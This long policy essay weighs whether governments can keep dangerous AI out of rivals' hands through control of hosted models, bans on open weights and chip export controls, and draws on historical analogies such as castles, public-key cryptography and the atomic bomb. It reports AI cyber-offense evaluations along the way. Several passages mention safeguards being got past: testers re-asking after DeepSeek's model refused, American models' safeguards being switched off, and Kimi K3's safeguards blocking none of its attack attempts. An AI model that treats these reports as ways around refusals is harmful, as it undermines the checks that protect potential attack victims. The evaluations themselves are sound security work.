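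A government with power over a developer can stop a hosted model at any time, but it can stop an open-weight model only before the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and said it would release the weights by July 27. Between those dates, Uren reports, the US Treasury Secretary said that sanctions were "on the table". China's government could have stopped the release by ordering Moonshot not to publish, much as the Commerce Department had stopped Fable 5. The weights came out on July 27, according to Park (2026), in *Amodei Draws the Post-K3 Policy Line*, and after that an order to Moonshot could no longer stop the use of copies held by others.

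### How good the remaining copies are

If a government shut down every hosted frontier model, the public would still have the open-weight models already in circulation. How much this matters depends on how far those models trail the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured that gap for cyberattacks in July 2026. Its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

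AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. Of these, 18 required a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 an experienced practitioner and eight an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

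The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. "The Last Ones", the range AISI describes in most detail, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A successful attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model not quite seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leading models.

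AISI concluded that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, a range that describes GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. For models released between January and September 2025, the range was 6 to 10 months. DeepSeek's lag on the simulated network was longer.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek 28 cents. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again.

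AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks had no defenders and did not penalize a model for setting off an alarm, so success on them does not mean success against a well-guarded company. There were fewer networks than narrow tasks, and AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence. When a model stalled, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. They probably underestimated the open models slightly, because they made no special effort to get the best out of them. The results cover only cyberattacks and do not carry over to biology. AISI also declined to predict whether open models would catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April.

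A second evaluation, published four days before Kimi K3's weights were released, seemed to support the opposite conclusion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a joint project of the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One test used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scored how far each model got toward turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder reports an average of 76% for the leading American models. The most serious result is making the target run any code the attacker chooses, which the leading models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

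On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two strongest closed models had done so six and seven times. The evaluators called the work preliminary and based it on a small set of tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got worse results from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards blocked none of its attempts at the attacks.

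The two findings are more compatible than they appear, because one describes a gap in time and the other a gap in ability. When the leaders improve suddenly, a follower that reaches their old level on schedule can still look far behind. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 completed it in July, though much less reliably.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. By December, AISI had partly answered the question it left open in July. The model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new and better-protected networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was one of two models the Commerce Department had restricted in June. Some five months later, anyone could download a model that equaled it on these tests, and no company could switch the copies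 off. Filters on Claude's answers may have kept this ability from Moonshot at first, but not for long, and Moonshot's engineers may well have developed it themselves.

AISI thinks the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones has broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for another open model, GLM-5.3, using a separate index. The best closed models have also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, solved the institute's hardest network in every run they completed.

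Because open models lag hosted ones by about half a year, a government that seized control of the hosted models would gain about that much time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can prepare, and half a year is enough to repair a good deal of software, but it is much too short for a lasting monopoly. The lag might grow if the hosted models disappeared, because open developers could no longer distill them. How much it would grow depends on how heavily those developers rely on distillation, which is disputed.

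### What a ban on open weights could still achieve

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the obvious response is to stop developers from publishing them. Some American proposals would restrict open models, while others would promote them. The Biden administration's export controls on weights covered only closed models, as Just Security notes, and the Trump administration chose not to enforce them. Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning the import and export of all models, including open ones, between the United States and China. In July 2026, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

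The best argument for a ban is probably that it could stop future releases by developers within the state's reach. Existing copies of Kimi K3 will not become much more capable, apart from what users add through further training and better tools, so defenders could eventually catch up if no stronger open model followed. A ban would matter most for abilities that no open model has yet, such as serious help with building a biological weapon. A government can also lift an unnecessary ban, but it cannot undo a disastrous release.

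A government could also make mainstream services drop existing models. Most people use a website that distributes models or pay a cloud company to run one, rather than keeping a terabyte of weights and the machines to run them at home. If those businesses had to drop a model, far fewer people would use it, even though the file survived elsewhere.

A ban might not reduce the danger as sharply as it reduces the number of holders. Amodei, who says Anthropic has never advocated a ban, objected that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A hypothetical calculation supports his objection. Suppose that each of a million law-abiding users has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and each of 100 criminals has a one-in-10,000 chance. The law-abiding users contribute about 0.1% to the yearly risk and the criminals about 1%. A ban that every law-abiding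 user obeyed and every criminal ignored would remove 99.99% of the holders but lower the risk only from about 1.1% to 1%.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out people who would do harm only if it were easy. Smith's angry teenager might give up if no ordinary website offered him a suitable model. The PaperCut attacker, who rehearsed on his own laboratory network, would probably have kept a copy.

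A ban disarms honest users, including defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and the models could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without having to send sensitive data outside the company. The developer of a closed model could offer verified defenders a less restricted version, but they would then depend on its permission.

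The companies' letter generalized from cases like this, arguing that many independent researchers find and fix more problems than a few owners can. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. In his example from biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. Both positions can be right if the answer differs by field, and what happened at Hugging Face is not evidence about biological weapons.

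Many people in this debate therefore prefer licensing or testing to a ban. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers, with more openness for models that pass a rigorous risk assessment. A contributor to Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but wants developers of open models to have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. Amodei wants mandatory pre-release tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. In the United States, a licensing law might face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building in free-speech protections anyway.

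All these schemes rightly act before publication, but an American law can only govern developers American officials can reach. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro all came from China. Amodei accepts that effective testing would have to be global and would need Beijing's agreement, which he thinks is possible for biological weapons because they would endanger China too. Uren expected Beijing to stop tolerating powerful open models for its own reasons. The export controls China proposed in October were milder than that. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), they would simplify licensing for open-source exports and exempt technology that is already public.

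## Whether control of chips can replace control of software

American officials cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its models' weights, but they can try to keep it from getting the chips it needs to train them. Premise 3 of the disarmament model is that rivals need things that are bulky and can be found. Files are neither, so anyone applying the model to AI has good reason to concentrate on hardware. If a government decided who could have large numbers of advanced chips, uncontrolled copies of the software might matter much less.

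### Why chips resemble fortresses

Chips are rival goods, like cannon, so a government that confiscates them deprives their owner of their use. An advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, few companies can make one, and frontier developers need them in huge numbers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think-tank study of American export controls, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at roughly 25,000 and cites expert estimates that the number could rise to millions by 2030. The study describes AI as the real target of the controls, because nobody can build the most advanced systems without enormous amounts of compute.

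Large numbers of AI chips need a large building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the industry through satellite images, permits and company documents. Its public database, *AI data centers*, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

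Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built such a site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), land clearing began in October 2023 and one building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI inferred the latter partly from smears of color on the cooling fans in satellite pictures, a sign that the blades are turning. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate how many chips the site holds. They used the number, type and size of the cooling units to work out how much electricity each building could use, and set aside one zone of the campus because it had too few units for powerful AI chips. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips filled the other buildings. Their estimate is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Together these match about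 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of measure.

The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. A roof shows how much heat a building can shed, but not which chips are inside or what they are calculating. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like banks' identity checks on customers. Even so, 100,000 chips in one place are hard to hide, and a government can send inspectors into buildings on its own soil.

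### Where a state can intervene

Khawam argues that export controls can still do some good after a developer has published its weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chokepoints are stages of production that a few firms dominate, and chip production has several.

The earliest stage is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and American export controls restrict the sale of advanced machines to China. In a September 2026 report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expected that China would probably not have its own until after 2030. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, therefore uses older machines. It fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. A blockade works best at this stage because the machines are few and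 very large, and hardly anyone knows how to build them.

High-bandwidth memory is another chokepoint. AI chips need these stacks of memory chips beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI considers this memory the tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Before the controls took effect, Chinese firms had bought more than ten million stacks, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

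Finished chips are smaller and more numerous, so a state must rely more on paperwork. It can require a license for each export and keep a register of buyers. For example, the US Commerce Department set conditions in January 2026 when it relaxed its policy on selling the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China. According to the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, the buyer must screen out unauthorized remote users, and the exporter must list the intended remote users in China and several other countries. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, adds that the processing power exported may not exceed half of what goes to American customers.

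That ceiling is generous. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. So a government can lose much of the value of a chokepoint through the exports it licenses, even if no chips are smuggled.

The last stage is the rental of chips in data centers. A cloud company can cut off a customer about as quickly as Anthropic switched off its models in June. But unlike cannon, rented chips can be used without being moved. A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia without customs officers seeing anything cross the border.

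### What gets through

Control of a chokepoint has to cover parts as well as finished products. According to Epoch AI, someone who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory made by one of two South Korean firms, Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 of them will contain high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese firms can make more easily, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled parts.

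People also smuggle complete chips. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Epoch AI puts the price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, at about $40,000. Each B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so $10 billion would buy 250,000 B300s, equivalent to about 625,000 H100s. This is probably an upper limit, since some of the money must have gone on older chips and servers. But it would be nearly eight times what Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that the company had broken no trade laws. He also said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

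Developers can smuggle some chips and rent others. Kratsios accused Moonshot of breaking the chip rules as well as distilling American models to make Kimi K3. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his claim that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Some firms may have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that the license requirement for companies headquartered in China covers their subsidiaries in any country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

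Most of the renting was legal until November 19, 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect. It requires licenses for advanced American chips in overseas data centers that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reported that Chinese companies had been getting as much as a quarter of their computing power from overseas data centers, most notably in Malaysia. According to Rhodium Group's December research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, the rule also adds license requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion is high, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Four days after the rule took effect, the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying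 American compute to Chinese customers, and six other Southeast Asian entities.

Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast was made a week after the rule took effect. Z.ai, which made the GLM models, had already missed a November date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The new rule could push the release into 2027.

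These reports affect how to interpret the half-year lag of open-weight models behind closed ones, because AISI measured it while Chinese developers could still rent chips legally and smugglers were apparently supplying more. If the rule holds and the lag grows to a year or longer, chip control will have achieved a delay that control of files could not. But a six-month lag only delays open-weight models and does not prevent their release.

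### Chips that China makes itself

A king who held all the bronze could stop a lord from making cannon, but a large country denied chips may learn to make its own. On present figures, China is a long way from making enough. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and most of Nvidia's are much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia would produce 23 million and Huawei 880,000, less than 4% as much. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Epoch AI thinks its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times as much memory as its whole domestic supply, which Epoch AI calls implausible, would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

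Epoch AI also estimated that, under a very optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, the year in which American companies trained models that the US government considered dangerous enough to restrict. Huawei can therefore remain far behind Nvidia and still give Chinese developers enough chips to train models comparable to those American companies trained a few years earlier.

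The chips also have to work well in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Much of the trouble comes from software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them, but says they can still train on Chinese chips at greater cost.

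Running a finished model on Chinese chips has proved easier than training one. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are also beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

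Huang and others argue that tighter controls only speed up China's move to self-reliance. They may be partly right, because developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and the problems they report help Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI thinks this cycle could become important but has barely begun. More customers would not solve Huawei's immediate problem, which is supply. In September 2026, the company shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Huawei does not have enough memory, and SMIC lacks the best lithography machines. The controls probably encourage Chinese substitutes, but they also restrict the supplies needed to make them.

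### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A perfect blockade of chips would still leave the problem of diffusion, the spread of an ability to more people. Diffusion depends on how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, such as the ability to break into a particular kind of network. This includes the compute a developer uses once to train a model and the compute users need each time they run it.

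Running a frontier model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3 in compressed form takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and an Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them could store the whole model, though running it would take a few more to hold intermediate results. A satellite can find a building with 100,000 chips but not a cabinet with a dozen. Control of chips can therefore stop someone from training a large model far more easily than from running one that somebody else has published.

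The cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Some costs have fallen even faster. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run language models, cites earlier figures from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold on some other measures.

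Better chips account for only a small part of this. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips improves by 37% a year. If the whole cost falls 13-fold and hardware contributes a factor of 1.37, other causes have to supply the remaining factor of 9.5, since

13 ÷ 1.37 ≈ 9.5

These causes include better algorithms, smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and lower profit margins among sellers. A government can keep new chips from a rival, but better algorithms are ideas and programs, which spread as easily as model weights. A shortage of chips may even encourage their development. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

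None of these prices says how fast the cost of training falls. To see why the rate matters, consider a compute threshold, a legal line drawn at a certain number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes exactly 10^26 operations to train today, and that better algorithms cut the requirement threefold every year. After five years it is

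10^26 ÷ 3^5 = 10^26 ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10^23

A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would then miss every developer who trained efficiently. To cover models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to lower it 243-fold. This figure assumes a threefold rate. With a twofold rate, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24, and with a fivefold rate to about 3 × 10^22.

The change reduces the hardware and time needed for training. Running at full speed, 100 H100s would take about 16 years to perform 10^26 operations, so doing it quickly requires a site like Horinger, which could finish in a week. The same 100 chips could perform 4 × 10^23 operations in 24 days. Real training is slower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, but even a run of several months would be feasible. Forty B300s would provide the same computing power for about $1.6 million at current prices, and they would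 fit in an ordinary server room. If computing power per dollar also rose 37% each year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $85,000 after five years.

Lowering the threshold keeps the ability covered by the law but makes the law much harder to enforce. At 10^26 operations, a regulator has to watch a few companies with enormous data centers. A limit of 4 × 10^23 adds universities, hospitals and small firms, most of which are doing something harmless. A training threshold also does not cover people who only run models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. Small models may lag further on long tasks like AISI's simulated attacks. But if the pattern holds even roughly, abilities that require a data center this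 year will soon be available on a gaming computer.

### Why the largest owner still gains most

A defender of the disarmament model can reply that better algorithms help everyone, and that the owner of the most chips gains most from them. Suppose one side has 14 units of compute and the other has one. If better algorithms triple what each unit can do, the two sides have the equivalent of 42 and three. The ratio is still 14 to one, but the leader is now ahead by 39 units instead of 13. It can use the difference for more experiments, more AI agents looking for software flaws, or a larger model that nobody else can train.

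The ratio of 14 to one matches Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate, which put Horinger's capacity at about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site by this measure. Horinger could therefore run about one fourteenth as many copies of the same model at the same speed. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity. Horinger is also less efficient, with roughly 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt compared with about 1,200 at Colossus 2, though China's abundant energy makes this less of a handicap than it would be elsewhere.

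In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that computing capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Whoever can buy the newest chips gets more of that improvement. This supports RAND's 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, which predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in ability and argued that America's lasting advantage was the total compute it could use. An economy or an army with 14 times as many capable agents has a large advantage even if its rival's agents are just as good.

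Control of most chips can replace control of software in contests where quantity decides the outcome, but it does much less against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Judged by memory alone, Horinger's 105,000 newer chips could hold about 9,500 copies of Kimi K3, and an attacker with a single dangerous task may need only one.

### Lead, delay and exclusion

Chip control is well suited to holding a lead. Rhodium Group estimated how different policies would change the gap between the compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms. If Washington enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing H200s, the gap would double from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 it would reach 17-fold if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but shrink to fivefold if production went very well. If Washington instead let Chinese firms rent chips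 through American cloud companies, the gap would fall to fivefold or threefold by 2030. The gap therefore depends heavily on policy in the next few years and on Chinese chip production later.

The value of a lead depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls think the United States has limited time to use its advantage in compute. They argue that it can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang and his allies see recursive self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI development. If the first group is right and models soon build their own successors, a lead of a year or two might become permanent, and chip control could then produce lasting superiority. It would still not give the leader exclusive possession of AI, because others would keep the models and chips they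 already had.

Delay is a more modest aim, and there is fairly good evidence that controlling chips can achieve it. Moonshot's expected wait would give defenders another six months to prepare. This helps only if they use the time, and the benefit is lost if an AI company builds a more dangerous model in the meantime.

Chip control is the wrong tool for permanently excluding a rival. Even Rhodium Group's widest gap is a ratio, so China's compute can grow while the gap stays the same. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If American capacity only doubled each year from 2026 to 2030, it would grow 16-fold, and a China with one seventeenth of it would have nearly as much compute as the United States has now. Better algorithms would also let China do more with each chip.

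Louis XIII could leave ordinary houses alone because better masonry would not turn them into castles. A government that tried to keep a fixed AI capability from everyone else would have to keep extending its controls as better software reduced the computing power needed, from data centers to server rooms and eventually to gaming computers. It could do some of this on its own territory, with considerable surveillance. Abroad, it would need other governments, including the rivals it wants to disarm, to register their chips or pool them under a treaty.

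## Seizing weapons and preventing their reinvention

Premise 4 of the disarmament model is that disarmed rivals stay disarmed. Seizing every copy of every dangerous AI model would not ensure this, because the people who built the models would still know how they did it, and other people could work it out. A ruler can in principle remove existing weapons once and for all, but has to keep preventing new ones for as long as somebody has the knowledge, the means and a reason to build them.

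Early modern kings removed the stock and left the knowledge alone. Louis XIII had castles pulled down, but masons still knew how to build them. Gunfounders, the craftsmen who cast cannon, used much the same skills as bell-founders, and no king thought of abolishing church bells. A lord who wanted to rearm needed hundreds of men and years of work in plain view. A ruler can tolerate the knowledge whenever

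time to rebuild > time to notice + time to intervene

For a castle, the left side was several years and the right side perhaps a few months. Whether premise 4 holds for AI depends on how long a lost capability takes to rebuild and whether anyone can see the work in progress.

### A cipher invented twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key, and armies went to great trouble to distribute them. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered the technique first and kept it secret.

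James Ellis, who first thought of encrypting messages without a shared secret, wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he and everyone else had thought this obviously impossible, so nobody had any reason to look for it. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report whose unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterward, so that an eavesdropper would hear only a jumble. The scheme was impractical, but the receiver needed no secret from the caller. Ellis wondered whether ordinary ciphers could do the same, and one night in bed he proved in a few minutes that they could in principle. He wrote up the proof in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a workable method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found more.

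In one of Williamson's methods, two people openly agree on a small number x and a large number q. One of them picks a secret number a, divides x^a by q and sends the remainder. The other picks a secret number b and does the same with x^b. Each then raises the number he received to the power of his own secret number, divides by q and takes the remainder. Both get the remainder of x^(ab), which they can use as a key. If x is 3, q is 17 and the secret numbers are 6 and 3, they send each other 15 and 10, and both end up with 9. An eavesdropper could find secret numbers this small by trial and error, but that is impractical when the numbers are very large and well chosen.

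The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in 1976. They did not know of GCHQ's work, which was disclosed only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In April 1977, three MIT researchers described essentially Cocks's method, less than three and a half years after he had. Academic researchers also found a family of ciphers that, by Ellis's account, GCHQ had not anticipated, though these proved weak.

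GCHQ had nothing to seize, because the discovery required no special material or workshop. It could not even have warned the academics off without hinting that there was something to find. American officials later spent most of two decades trying to restrict strong encryption, and largely gave up once ordinary computers could run it. Encryption mostly protects people, so the failure did little harm, but dangerous mathematics would have been just as hard to restrict. Ideas for training AI models more efficiently are also mathematical and often short. But unlike Diffie and Hellman, AI researchers usually have to test their ideas on many chips to find out which ideas work.

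### Bombs that were hard to copy

Nuclear weapons are the best case for the view that a weapon can be hard to reinvent. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that people could partly "uninvent" the bomb, because building one depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down, like how to ride a bicycle. If the last bomb designers die without training successors, their tacit knowledge dies with them, even though nuclear physics textbooks will survive. Anyone who wanted a bomb after that would have to repeat much of the original invention.

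The article that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996) takes its first evidence from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the design. By 1945 the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering that the physicists had not foreseen, such as molding explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting them off at almost exactly the same instant.

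Later bomb programs had help and still took longer than the American one. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description and diagram of the American bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists tried to copy it and needed four years, slightly more than the Americans had taken to invent it. The program's leader said they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos and still took five years. Its engineers never learned to cast explosive charges of exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. American officials said China had given Pakistan the complete design of a tested bomb, and even then the Pakistanis took several years to master it.

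MacKenzie and Spinardi noted limits to this evidence. Nearly all the programs also had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. Governments also differed in how urgently they wanted a bomb. Tacit knowledge seems to matter less for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, which three of the four countries that followed the United States took faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledged that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly.

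An American experiment in the 1960s weakens their argument further. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to build it, so the experiment hardly tested the hands-on skill that the Soviet and British engineers struggled with. It does suggest that a competent team can recover the design on paper.

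A state that wanted to rebuild the bomb would also need things that inspectors can look for. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and a place to test in an admittedly incomplete list. Ritchie's *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) concludes that lasting disarmament requires dismantling the whole system of materials, skills and institutions behind the warheads and building new forms of governance. So nuclear reinvention would be slow mainly because it takes large, conspicuous plants, and lost skill would add to the delay.

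For AI too, a stolen or published recipe may not be enough. DeepSeek knew how to train large models and still failed to do so on Huawei's chips. But AI would be much harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons, because uninvention works by letting a profession die out. Bomb designers' skills have almost no other use, and in the 1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. People who train models for medicine or translation practice most of the skills they would need to build a forbidden one. A government could let those skills lapse only by giving up most of the benefits of AI.

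### The guns of Tokugawa Japan

Some people cite Japan as proof that a society can abandon a weapon it knows how to make. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin described how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, brought gunmaking under central license and let it dwindle. He thought the warrior class welcomed the decline, since a peasant with a gun could kill a trained swordsman. Readers have often taken his book as a parable for nuclear disarmament.

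Historians of Japan doubt much of this story. The guns did not disappear. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes farmers using them as tools, chiefly to drive off animals that ate their crops. Lords also kept guns in their armories. After the 1630s the country had more than two centuries of near-complete internal peace, so nobody had much reason to buy more guns or improve them. The shogunate enforced something like an exclusive right to decide who could have guns and what for, as Weber's state does, but it never came close to holding all the guns itself.

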